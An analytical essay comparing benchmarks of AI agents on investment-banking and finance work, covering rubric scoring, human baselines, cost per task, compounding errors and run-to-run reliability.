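Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026) gives scores as of September for the 160 banking tasks in APEX-Agents. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked first, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with a pass rate of 69.3% and Claude Opus 5 with 66.6%. With 160 tasks, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The rise of 44 points since January is far too large to be luck, but Mercor had also changed the harness. The new harness, Loop, did not help every model, as GPT-OSS-120B passed 0.9% of the tasks on it, compared with 2.7% in January. That is weak evidence about stronger models, since a score so close to zero has little room to fall. Vidgen and colleagues also released the tasks, rubrics and reference answers in January, so later models may have been trained on some of that material.

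In one task that Mercor describes in detail, the agent gets a finished merger model and has to raise the assumed synergies by 4.8 percentage points and reduce an assumed fall in the buyer's share price by 2.1 points. It then fills in two small tables that show how the deal affects each company's shareholders at different prices and proportions of cash. The rubric checks eight cells, each to two decimal places. An agent that gets five right earns 62.5% on the rubric and fails the task.

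This is real analyst work, and an agent that can do it reliably would be useful. But as in the Kenvue task, someone else has already built the financial model. Mercor thinks agents still can't reliably build a complex model from scratch, and APEX-Agents mostly doesn't test this.

In DeepFinance, Hahn and colleagues tested 22 configurations, each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort, and collected ten successful attempts per task from each. These are eight of the results.

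| Model | Rubric score | 95% interval | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% | 49.5–66.2 | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8% | 46.2–64.4 | $8.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.6% | 46.0–63.9 | $6.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.3% | 46.9–62.2 | $1.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.2% | 40.2–54.8 | $0.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.6% | 40.7–51.3 | $12.02 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 44.2% | 38.8–50.3 | $9.41 |
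| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.4% | 34.6–48.8 | $2.84 |

The intervals are wide mainly because there are only 21 tasks. To calculate them, Hahn and colleagues redrew the tasks and attempts at random 100,000 times and averaged the scores in each draw. For GPT-6 Astra, 95% of those averages fell between 49.5% and 66.2%. Hahn and colleagues also compared the top four models in pairs on the same draws, so that an easy or hard set of tasks would affect both models alike, and still found no clear winner.

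OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top six places, and Muse Wonder, the best model from any other company, is 13.4 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Hahn and colleagues write that the gap is widening at the frontier, but a single round of tests can't show whether a gap is growing. It also can't show whether DeepFinance scores, which started low in November, have stayed low. Only a second round with newer models can measure how fast they change.

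The newest models do appear on Finance Agent, the benchmark of research questions. On November 19, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, Gemini 4 Neon second with 68.56% and Gemini 4 Carbon eighth with 67.16%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader on CoworkerBench, was 27th with 60.75%, just above the older GPT-6 Astra's 60.43%.

May's best score of 64% was on version 1.1, so the higher score on version 2.1 doesn't show that agents improved. The top twenty models on version 2.1 are within seven points of each other, so a bank choosing between them would learn little from their order.

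DAYJOB: Finance covers corporate finance, banking, credit, investing and real assets. Surge AI calls its results scores, but they look like pass rates. Several models score exactly zero, which would be very unlikely with partial credit, and every figure matches a whole number of passes out of 400 attempts. In the tax version, an attempt passes if it earns at least 95% of the rubric.

The leaderboard includes older and newer versions of several models, which makes it possible to see progress on a single test.

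| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 5: 23.8% | 5.5: 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 5: 18.3% | 5.1: 36.5% |
| GPT Sol | 5.6: 11.8% | 6.1: 33.5% |
| Grok | 4.6: 21.0% | 4.7: 26.5% |

If Surge AI graded all of these the same way, agents are improving quickly on long finance assignments as well as on short answers. Three of the four families gained more than 18 points, but the best agent still fails more than half of its attempts.

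Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are missing from DAYJOB: Finance, DeepFinance and Mercor's September top ten. Their Finance Agent scores are a poor substitute, because a model can answer research questions well and still produce poor deliverables.

### Why 58% on one test is not 58% on another

The best rubric scores on BankerToolBench, BIGFINANCEBENCH and DeepFinance are almost identical, at 58.1%, 58.8% and 57.6%, but the tasks are very different. GPT-5.4's score on BankerToolBench is for workbooks and slide decks that take a banker about five hours, while GPT-6 Astra's on DeepFinance is for assignments that would take an estimated 27. BIGFINANCEBENCH didn't require agents to produce a file. Hahn and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4, so there is no direct way to convert between their scale and BankerToolBench's.

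The benchmarks also use different scoring rules. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, lists a weighted rubric score for BankerToolBench and plain accuracy for the original Finance Agent. For version 2 of Finance Agent, it lists both partial credit and the share of questions where the answer passed every check. Samaya AI's FrontierFinance has one score for all criteria and another for only the essential ones.

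Suppose a merger model meets six minor criteria and fails two critical ones. It would score 18 out of 38 points (47%) with BankerToolBench's weights of 3 and 10, and six out of eight (75%) with DeepFinance's equal weights. It would fail under the rule in APEX-Agents.

The number of criteria per task affects the gap between an agent's rubric score and its pass rate. On the APEX-Agents banking tasks, which have about three criteria each, the gap for Gemini 3.7 Flash is less than six points. On BankerToolBench, the gap for GPT-5.4 is 42 points. An agent can easily get a workbook mostly but not entirely right, which rarely happens with a short answer.

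Comparing the same models across tests shows how much the task matters.

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1, accuracy | DeepFinance, rubric score | DAYJOB: Finance, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | 54.8% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.66% | 41.4% | 30.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | 29.8% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.82% | 54.3% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.59% | 34.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.43% | 57.6% | 37.3% |

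GPT-6 Astra ranks last of these six on Finance Agent but first on DeepFinance. Inkling 2 Small, a cheap model from Thinking Machines, is level with Claude Opus 5.5 on research questions but 25 points behind it on DeepFinance. Gemini 3.7 Flash varies even more between tests, leading Mercor's banking list with a pass rate of 71.3% but scoring 5.3% on DAYJOB: Finance.

These tests also use different harnesses and reasoning settings, so the task may not explain all of the gaps. Still, the pattern fits the idea that most current models can find a figure in a filing and calculate with it, but far fewer can keep a long assignment consistent throughout. A high score on a question-answering test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can build a buyout model.

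### The tests that AI companies run themselves

On its internal benchmark of investment-banking modeling, OpenAI reported 68.4% for GPT-5.2 and 87.3% for GPT-5.4, a gain of 18.9 points. On BankerToolBench, the same two models scored 56.1% and 58.1%, a gain of only two points. The gain may be smaller on BankerToolBench because its rubrics include many criteria on presentation and sourcing, which could dilute a real improvement in modeling. OpenAI may also have tuned GPT-5.4 for tasks like those in its own test. Outsiders can't check either explanation because OpenAI's benchmark is private.

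Fortune reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had given contractors early access to an AI meant to replace entry-level tasks at investment banks. Lau and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the first leading models with public evidence of tuning for investment banking. The model card for Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* mentions training data built around the work of experts, including the company's own finance analysts. The model scores 61.62% on Finance Agent and 9.3% on DAYJOB: Finance.

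Lau and colleagues tried such training on two small Qwen models, using 80 BankerToolBench tasks for training and the other 20 for testing. Depending on the method, the smaller model's rubric score rose from 1% to 11% or 13%, and the larger one's from 3% to 12% or 14%. The models had never seen the test tasks, so they hadn't memorized the answers. But rubrics for the same type of task share templates, so some of the gain may have come from learning what the rubrics reward. The same could be true of much larger models whose developers train them on bankers' work.

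The Chinese developer MiniMax ran BankerToolBench on its open-weight M3 model, released in June. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax-M3*, the model scored 76.1, which is 18 points above GPT-5.4's score in the original study. The scores aren't comparable, because MiniMax used Claude Code as the harness and its own M2.7 model as the judge, while Lau and colleagues used OpenCode and Gandalf.

M3's result on APEX-Agents is a reason to doubt that its lead on BankerToolBench is as large as reported. MiniMax reported a score of 27.7 for M3 across all three professions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. That is far above the two open-weight models tested in January, which both had pass rates under 5%, but only a few points above GPT-5.2's 23.0%. On BankerToolBench, M3's reported lead over GPT-5.2 is 20 points. The tests cover different work, so M3 could be much better at one than the other, but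 a more generous judge on BankerToolBench is an obvious alternative explanation. Running Gandalf on M3's files would help settle the matter.

Software companies that sell to banks also publish tests. In September, Model ML, which makes AI software for finance, scored GPT-6 Astra at 80.88 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 80.79 on building slides. On DeepFinance, however, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 12 points. A team might reasonably treat the two models as equals for making slides, but not for producing a valuation from a messy data room.

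### What a task costs

On DeepFinance, the average cost of a completed task ranged from $0.12 for GPT-6 Luna, which scored 26.4%, to $12.02 for Claude Fable 5.1. More expensive models did not reliably score higher, and Fable 5.1 came sixth. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.3 points less than GPT-6 Astra at about a sixth of the cost, and GPT-6.1 Terra was the cheapest model to score above 30%.

The number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) does not predict cost either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 processed more than nine times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra but cost about the same.

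The differences are even larger on research questions. On Finance Agent, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $4.83 per question and takes about three and a half minutes. Muse Ember scores 5.6 points lower and costs $0.06. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $7.98, takes almost 38 minutes and scores lower than both.

Model ML reports that slide tasks cost $4.65 each with GPT-6 Astra, $12.71 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $2.01 with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 72.25. In Lau and colleagues' main harness, an agent took about 12 minutes per BankerToolBench task with Claude Opus 4.6 and 16 minutes with GPT-5.2.

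These figures exclude the time a person spends checking and repairing the result, which is likely to cost far more. Using GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol adds $5.56 to the cost of a DeepFinance task, less than an analyst paid $60 an hour earns in six minutes. Astra also scored 3.3 points higher. If that lead is real, it would probably save the analyst more time than that on an assignment of this length, but with only 21 tasks it could be due to chance.

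## How do skilled people score on the same work?

Only one of the four banking benchmarks, Kensho's FrontierFinance, has scores for professionals who did the tasks independently. They averaged 77.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% on the same tasks, about six points below the professionals and 29 below a perfect score. The best agent on DeepFinance meets 57.6% of the criteria, but nobody has tested whether a good analyst would meet all of them.

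### Where the 100% comes from

The expert who writes a task usually writes both its reference answer and its rubric, and adjusts them until they match. For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had experts grade their own reference answers while writing them. The researchers later ran the model judge on all 480 answers, and it marked every criterion as met. This confirms that a perfect score is possible and that the judge can recognize one, but not that a second banker working from only the request and the files would get one.

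A reference answer is also more polished than most analysts' work. The reference answers in BankerToolBench went through several rounds of review, which an analyst working alone overnight doesn't get. Lau and colleagues had bankers criticize each other's work and found that bankers' unreviewed files have flaws too.

| Benchmark | Who did the tasks | What the researchers reported | Human score on the rubric |
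|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | The bankers who wrote them | Time | None |
| APEX-Agents | Outside experts, 96 of 480 tasks | Time, faults in the tasks | None |
| FrontierFinance (Kensho) | Outside professionals, 10 of 25 tasks | Time, quality | 77.2% |
| DeepFinance | Not described | Average time, basis not stated | None |

Independent experts did 96 of Vidgen and colleagues' tasks. The researchers used this work to check the tasks and the time estimates, but did not report how many of the 96 answers passed, which would have given a human pass rate. An expert, like an agent, could have failed a task by misreading one input.

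The bankers who rated files for BankerToolBench saw only work by AI agents, so their ratings don't show how often they would have called a colleague's first draft ready to send.

Hahn and colleagues write that agents struggle to challenge an assumption in the files, even where a human analyst would do so "instinctively". That is plausible, but they have no human scores to support it. In the Corliss task, for example, nobody knows how many analysts would notice that completing the deal on April 1 lowers the price.

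### What a fair comparison needs

A human baseline has to come from people who didn't write the tasks, because the writers already know what each request means and where the traps are. Participants need the same files, instructions and tools as the agent, and they should see the rubric if the agent can. The same graders should then mark both sets of work without knowing whether a person or the agent made each file, because a grader who expects mistakes from an AI may look harder for them.

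Readers also need to know how the comparison with humans worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources people could use and any differences from the AI's test. Those without a human baseline should explain why.

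Few benchmark makers in other fields provide this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Fifty-two of the reports have no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 states a time limit for participants.

The human score also depends on how researchers combine people's results. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the adjusted human score on a set of hard mathematics problems is around 30% when averaged over teams, but 52% when a problem counts as solved if any team solves it. A single run of an agent would look worse against the best of several people than against a typical person.

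### Ten financial models built by people

The FrontierFinance study meets several of these conditions, since its volunteers were new to the tasks and had the same request and rubric as the agents. The volunteers were unpaid and had two to three years of experience in financial modeling. Krumdick and colleagues report one human-built model for each of ten tasks but don't say how many people took part.

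| Kind of model | Company or deal | Expert (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Cisco and Splunk | 77.5 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Merger | Johnson & Johnson and Shockwave | 73.0 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| Three-statement | Merck | 67.6 | 73.8 | 36.5 |
| Three-statement | Rackspace | 77.4 | 49.2 | 67.6 |
| Buyout | Electronic Arts | 72.2 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| Buyout | Walgreens | 74.4 | 61.6 | 35.3 |
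| Lender | Carnival | 79.8 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Lender | MGM | 76.0 | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| DCF | AutoZone | 88.6 | 78.7 | 58.7 |
| DCF | Thor | 85.0 | 70.5 | 61.1 |
| Average | | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 |

GPT-5.4 outscored the expert on three tasks, and Opus 4.6 on two. On the two merger models, GPT-5.4 and the experts had the same average. The experts did best on the DCF models, where they led GPT-5.4 by 12 points and Opus 4.6 by 27.

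The graders also judged that it would be quicker to start again than to repair one of the ten human-built workbooks, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. A workbook worth repairing isn't necessarily ready for a client, so these counts don't by themselves support the statement in the study's abstract that the experts were more likely to produce client-ready work.

People and agents lost points for different reasons. The experts' workbooks were well organized, with correctly linked formulas and working sensitivity tables, but their forecasting was weaker. Some assumed that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales, or used a short historical average when the figures showed a clear trend. A senior banker who disagrees with a growth rate in a working model can change it in a minute, but broken links between the financial statements take much longer to fix.

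The agents took about an hour or less per task, compared with 18.3 hours for the experts. The average cost across all 25 tasks was $14.84 for GPT-5.4 and $16.00 for Opus 4.6. A bank would probably have someone repair GPT-5.4's drafts, but Krumdick and colleagues didn't time anyone doing this.

### How firm is the six-point gap?

The experts' lead over GPT-5.4 averaged 6.3 points, but it varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 11.0. For a sample of ten, the 95% interval is:

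6.3 ± 2.26 × 11.0/√10 = 6.3 ± 7.9

The experts' true average lead over GPT-5.4 could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 14.1 points, a range that includes no lead. The Rackspace task alone accounts for almost half of GPT-5.4's deficit, and without it the gap is 3.8 points. The experts' lead over Opus 4.6 is clearer, at 15.4 points with an interval from 4.7 to 26.0.

These intervals cover only the variation between tasks. The study's biggest weakness is that a finance expert graded the financial models built by humans, while data annotators graded those built by agents. The annotators had finance degrees but were more used to building templates than whole models. Two or three of them graded each workbook.

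The annotators' scores correlated at 0.986 with each other and 0.965 with the lead expert's. But scores can correlate highly even if one side grades more generously, and a six-point difference could erase GPT-5.4's deficit or double it. Krumdick and colleagues don't mention hiding who made each workbook, and the graders could easily have known from the way the work was divided.

The model judge's scores can't replace this comparison. The judge gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5%, ten points above the experts' 77.2%, but it graded more generously than people did, and Krumdick and colleagues report no judge scores for the models the experts built.

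They argue that even a gap of about 6% is a critical threshold in professional use, because it often reflects failures in a model's structure. The number of workbooks that needed rebuilding supports this concern about Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's count differed from the experts' by one workbook.

### Professionals in the agent's seat

Barres and colleagues compared newer models with people on office work. They recruited 54 US professionals in business and financial operations, with five to ten years of experience, to do 36 of CoworkerBench's 100 simulated workdays. The professionals had the same inbox, files and simulated coworkers as the agents, and the same model judge graded them. After two practice days, they earned $100 for each workday and up to $50 more for the checks they passed.

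Twenty-one people each did the same eight workdays, four days alone and four with a chat assistant running on GPT-6 Astra. The other 33 each did three workdays from a set of 28, always with the assistant. The assistant could send messages and manage the calendar but couldn't open spreadsheets or documents. The agents in the table worked alone at their highest tested reasoning effort.

| | Eight days: checks passed (%) | Eight days: fully passed (%) | 28 days: checks passed (%) | 28 days: fully passed (%) |
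|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6 | 6.2 | – | – |
| People with the assistant | 59.6 | 24.4 | 58.7 | 19.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 54.0 | 0.0 | 70.1 | 18.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0 | 8.6 | 85.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.6 | 20.9 | 89.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 79.1 | 54.0 | 93.7 | 76.9 |

All eleven agents passed more checks on the eight days than people working alone. But people with the assistant fully passed 24.4% of those days, while GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the assistant, fully passed 8.6% on its own. Barres and colleagues had chosen eight days that agents mostly fail because of poor judgment, so a person may have been especially helpful there. On the broader set of 28 days, GPT-6 Astra alone did much better than people with the assistant.

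Barres and colleagues compared people and agents more closely, using the same checks for both. The human data covered 186 workdays, 126 of them with the assistant.

| Kind of check | People (%) | Average agent (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra (%) | Average agent's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69 | 95 | 98 | 26 (13 to 41) |
| Organizational, except discretion and fairness | 53 | 74 | 95 | 21 (9 to 33) |
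| Discretion and fairness | 56 | 57 | 80 | 1 (−11 to 15) |

When Barres and colleagues grouped the checks by skill, the average agent also had no clear lead over people on honesty or judging risk. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than people on every skill.

The conditions favored the agents. The clock ran at eight times normal speed for people, so three minutes of reading a handbook used 24 minutes of the simulated day. An agent could read the same handbook in one turn, using only 30 seconds. People were also new to the company, and in 98 of the 254 workdays they had never faced a similar situation.

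Participants explained why they had missed 286 of the checks, and said they would definitely or probably have met 204 of those in their own jobs. But their estimates of their own scores were 27 points too high on average and had no relation to their actual scores. The study team also reviewed 79 failed checks that participants insisted they had met. It found that the judge had graded two incorrectly and that four of the checks were unfair, so harsh grading explains very little of the result.

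Barres and colleagues treat the human scores as a lower bound, which seems right. The average agent only tied with people on discretion despite these advantages, so people working at a normal pace might well beat it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 24-point lead on the same checks would be harder to overcome.

None of this shows how the professionals would do in their own specialties, because Barres and colleagues picked tasks that needed no expertise in a particular field. They also avoided spreadsheets in the eight-day study.

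### Analysts' reports and AI reports

A third comparison is with work that people produced in their ordinary jobs. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 investment reports by analysts at two firms, covering 25 large US companies before their results for the first two quarters of the 2025 financial year. Four AI agents that search the web and write long reports covered the same companies at about the same dates, following instructions modeled on each firm's format. The agents were 2025 products running on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

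These are some of the results for one firm. The last column gives the best result among the four agents on each measure, which favors the AI side because no single agent led on every measure.

| Measure | Analysts | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) | 2.84 | 2.31 |
| Depth of analysis, same scale | 3.73 | 3.00 |
| Quality of assumptions, same scale | 1.91 | 2.00 |
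| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| Error in forecasts of free cash flow | 51.9% | 9.5% |
| Error across all forecasts | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Buy or sell advice in the right direction after six months | 53.3% | 76.9% |

The analysts wrote deeper reports and were much better at forecasting revenue and profit. They were far worse at forecasting free cash flow, so the overall errors are almost equal. A simple average of the six forecast measures would put Grok's agent slightly ahead of the analysts.

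After three months, the analysts' buy and sell advice was right 64.5% of the time, ahead of two agents and behind the other two. After six months, all four agents had a better record than the analysts. The test covered only 25 companies and one period in the stock market, so the six-month result is weak evidence that the agents were better at picking stocks.

GPT-5 assigned the quality scores. Haque and colleagues chose it as the judge because it agreed with human experts on 80% of paired comparisons, but those comparisons included only reports by AI agents, so they don't show that GPT-5 grades analysts' reports as people would. The analysts also hadn't written their reports for this rubric, but they had worked under normal conditions, with their usual sources and tools, which neither FrontierFinance nor CoworkerBench allowed.

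### What about the current models?

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have several successors, but none of the four banking benchmarks compares those newer models with independent professionals. The best of them have probably closed a gap as small as GPT-5.4's. On CoworkerBench, the single-run pass rate rose from 20.3% for GPT-5.5, released in April, to 68.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. On DAYJOB: Finance, Claude Opus gained almost 19 points between versions 5 and 5.5. Barres and colleagues also cite an October post by Mercor, which claims in the title that AI "now outperforms junior accountants".

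For the longest assignments, we can't estimate the gap even roughly. GPT-6 Astra's 57.6% on DeepFinance could be far below a good analyst's score or fairly close to it. BankerToolBench's 80-point bar is also hard to interpret without a human pass rate. FrontierFinance uses a different scale, but only two of the ten models built by humans scored above 80%, compared with one built by GPT-5.4 and none built by Opus 4.6.

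A proper test would be expensive but possible. Having one independent analyst do each DeepFinance task would take about 570 hours in total, if the published average is right. The researchers could then mix the analysts' files with the agents', remove the names and give them all to the same graders. Some graders might still guess which files came from an agent, for example from the way it built a spreadsheet, so the researchers should ask them to guess and report how often they were right.

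## Why does a mostly correct deliverable still fail?

GPT-5.4's model of the Raytheon merger came close to the banker's answer. It showed the purchase raising Raytheon's earnings per share by 15.2%, compared with 14.5% in the reference workbook that Lau and colleagues publish. Its total funding of $119.3 billion was within 3% of the banker's figure. It still scored only 54 out of 100. The balance sheet didn't balance, and Raytheon's own net income was typed in as a number instead of a formula. A vice president who checked the balance sheet would have sent the file back, even if the last line looked fine.

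### How small errors add up

Suppose a deliverable has n required items, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others. The probability that everything is right is:

P(all right) = pⁿ

| Required items | Each right 90% of the time | Each right 98% of the time | Each right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 43% | 85% | 99% |
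| 20 | 12% | 67% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% | 90% |

An agent that gets each item right 98% of the time would produce a flawless 100-item deliverable on 13% of attempts. To do so on half of its attempts, it would need 99.3% accuracy per item.

Real errors are correlated because many items depend on the same inputs. In the merger task Mercor describes, all eight cells depend on the same changes to the synergies and the buyer's share price. An agent that applies one of those changes wrongly could get every cell wrong, while one that applies them correctly has a good chance of getting all eight right.

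This kind of clustering raises the pass rate for a given average score. Suppose a deliverable has 100 items in ten groups of ten, and each group is right or wrong depending on a single input. If the agent gets each input right 98% of the time, its average score is 98%. The whole deliverable is right 82% of the time, compared with 13% if errors in the 100 items were independent.

The January results on APEX-Agents fit this pattern. Across the three professions, Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria. If each criterion had passed independently at that rate, about 11% of its attempts would have met them all, even allowing for the 171 tasks with only one or two criteria. Vidgen and colleagues report a pass rate of 24.0%. The difference is partly because some tasks are easier than others, so an agent tends to meet every criterion on those and few on the rest.

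Failed work also earns less partial credit on short tasks than on long ones. Mercor's September averages imply that Gemini 3.7 Flash met only about a fifth of the criteria on the banking tasks it failed. On BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4's files that scored below the 80-point bar must have averaged between 50 and 54 points.

### One wrong input in the Corliss valuation

An analyst can do every calculation in the Corliss valuation correctly and still mislead the committee by starting from the reconciled EBITDA of $7.180 million instead of the sustainable figure of $7.520 million. All figures in the table except the multiple are in millions of dollars.

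| | With 7.520 | With 7.180 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings × 8.735 (value of the whole business) | 65.684 | 62.717 |
| Less net debt | 11.290 | 11.290 |
| Less working-capital adjustment | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Value of the shares | 53.877 | 50.910 |
| Room above the April price of 50.803 | 3.074 | 0.107 |
| Room above the January price of 52.058 | 1.819 | −1.148 |

(The first product comes to 65.687 with the rounded multiple. The table keeps the figure that Hahn and colleagues give.)

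The value of the shares falls by about $2.97 million, which is the $0.34 million difference in earnings multiplied by 8.735. Earnings are 4.5% too low, but the value of the shares is 5.5% too low because the company's debt stays the same.

An analyst with the wrong earnings could still give the committee the right price and completion date, because the $50.803 million price depends on the share rights and the cash the Hale group must receive. But the buyer may pay no more than the shares are worth, and the analyst would have undervalued them. The committee would think it had $107,000 left to negotiate with when it had about $3.07 million. If the seller asked for another $500,000, the buyer might walk away from a deal within its limit. Completion in January would also appear to break the limit, although the correct valuation allows it.

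### Does one mistake count many times?

Hahn and colleagues publish nine Corliss criteria, and only the one requiring sustainable EBITDA of 7.51 to 7.53 would definitely fail. The full rubric has 136 equally weighted criteria. If ten depended on the earnings figure, this one choice would lower the score by about seven points.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, calls a rubric redundant when several criteria test the same requirement, so that the same behavior earns or loses points more than once. Separate criteria for earnings and the value of the shares are not redundant by this definition, because an analyst can get the first right and the second wrong. The problem here is closer to one in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which warns that an early error loses points repeatedly when later criteria depend on it.

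One solution, familiar from school exams, is to check whether the value of the shares follows from the agent's own earnings figure. An agent that used 7.180 would lose the points for earnings but keep those for the arithmetic. This separates poor judgment from poor calculation, but it can give a high score to a valuation that nobody should use. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, instead applies rules about which criteria depend on others before adding up the score.

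Counting every consequence makes sense if the score is meant to measure how useful the file is, since each wrong figure could mislead a reader. But the number of failed criteria is a poor guide to repair time, because with live formulas one change could correct all ten figures.

### BankerToolBench's three bars

Lau and colleagues apply three standards to the agents' work, and GPT-5.4's result depends heavily on which one a reader picks.

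| Standard | Result | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every critical criterion | 2% | GPT-5.4's work on the 100 tasks |
| Scores above 80 | 16% | GPT-5.4's work on the 100 tasks |
| "Sendable as-is" | 0% | Bankers' ratings of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

Work that meets the first standard should have no disqualifying fault. Bankers reviewed each critical criterion to check that a file failing it would be unfit to share with a client. A file that meets all of them may still need work, and Lau and colleagues note that even a score above 95 doesn't guarantee that a file is client-ready.

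Results under a standard this strict also depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. Gandalf wrongly fails 6.7% of the criteria that the work meets. If a rubric had twenty critical criteria and the judge's errors were independent, a perfect file would pass all twenty only about a quarter of the time. At Gandalf's lower error rate on technical criteria, it would pass about half the time. The 2% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often the work has no critical faults.

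The 80-point bar is much easier to meet. If the weights in a rubric add up to 500, a file can fail nine critical criteria worth 90 points in total and still score 82 out of 100. According to Gandalf, only 2% of GPT-5.4's files meet every critical criterion and 16% clear the bar, so at least seven in eight of its passing files fail a critical criterion.

Lau and colleagues chose 80 by comparing scores with the 172 ratings from 21 bankers. They counted a file as acceptable if the banker thought it needed light edits at most. For each possible threshold T, they then calculated:

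Relative risk = P(acceptable, if the score is at least T) / P(acceptable, if the score is below T)

The ratio was highest at 80, where a file above the threshold was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as one below it. But few files were acceptable overall. Bankers rated 13% as needing light edits and none as ready to send. These figures mean that at most 44% of the files above 80 were acceptable to bankers, however many files fell on each side of the threshold.

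The figure is more likely about a third. The two models' pass rates suggest that about one in eight of the rated files scored above 80. If so, bankers accepted about 34% of those files and 10% of the rest, and about two-thirds of the files they accepted scored below 80.

The sample also makes the threshold look better than it probably is. Only about 22 of the 172 ratings were acceptable, and Lau and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the threshold and to measure how well it worked. They correctly argue that the threshold is nearly as good a predictor as a second banker, whose equivalent ratio was 3.68, but bankers disagree so often that this is a modest achievement. The 16% is best read as the share of files that reach a score at which perhaps one banker in three would want only light edits.

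The third and simplest standard is a banker's judgment of whether the file is ready to send. None of the 172 ratings was at the top level, though the true share of files ready to send could still be as high as about 2%. The bankers also estimated the chance of a bad outcome, such as losing the deal, if the file went out unchanged. According to The Decoder, 55% of the ratings put that chance above 99%.

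### Passing once and passing every time

Repeated runs help separate systematic failures from more random ones. An agent that lacks necessary knowledge or never makes a necessary check will fail a task every time, while one that can do the task but sometimes slips will fail only some runs.

The table compares the two for the leading agent in each study. The last column shows the share of tasks the agent would pass every time if all tasks were equally hard and failures were random.

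| Benchmark and agent | Runs per task | Passed on a single run | Passed at least once | Passed every time | Every time, if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4 | 3 | 16% | 23% | 13% | 0.4% |
| CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 32% |
| APEX-Agents in January, Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 0.001% |

GPT-5.4 passed 13 of the 100 BankerToolBench tasks on every run and failed 77 on every run. The published rates imply that it passed each of the other ten exactly once. Its failures were therefore mostly systematic, and running the same agent again would seldom have fixed them. For some of the ten, the score may have only just crossed the pass mark, say from 79 to 81, which would make little difference to a banker.

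The completion date in the Corliss task is an even clearer case of systematic failure. Hahn and colleagues report that every attempt by the frontier models missed the $1.25 million saving from completing later, although several had noticed that the buyer could choose the date. Fixing a systematic failure requires a better model, better tools or better instructions. Lau and colleagues raised scores by adding banking knowledge and formatting guidance to the requests, which suggests that missing knowledge caused some of the failures.

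The CoworkerBench results are less predictable. On 34% of the tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra passed on some runs and failed on others, so it was often able to do the work but not reliably. Models with similar single-run results can differ greatly in reliability. Barres and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed 50.0% of tasks on a single run and Claude Opus 5.5 47.0%. Opus passed more tasks at least once (71% against 61%), but GPT-6 Astra passed far more on every run (40% against 24%), so it is the better choice for an employer who can't check the work before it goes out.

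The gap on APEX-Agents looks wider partly because Vidgen and colleagues ran each task eight times, giving the agent more chances to fail at least once. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for an agent running on GPT-5, which completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% every time. The study attributes such variation to randomness during the run, changes in the agent's behavior and ambiguity in the task. An incomplete request can therefore make an agent look unreliable. Grok 4.7, for example, asked for the missing payroll figure in one run of the truck task and guessed in the other.

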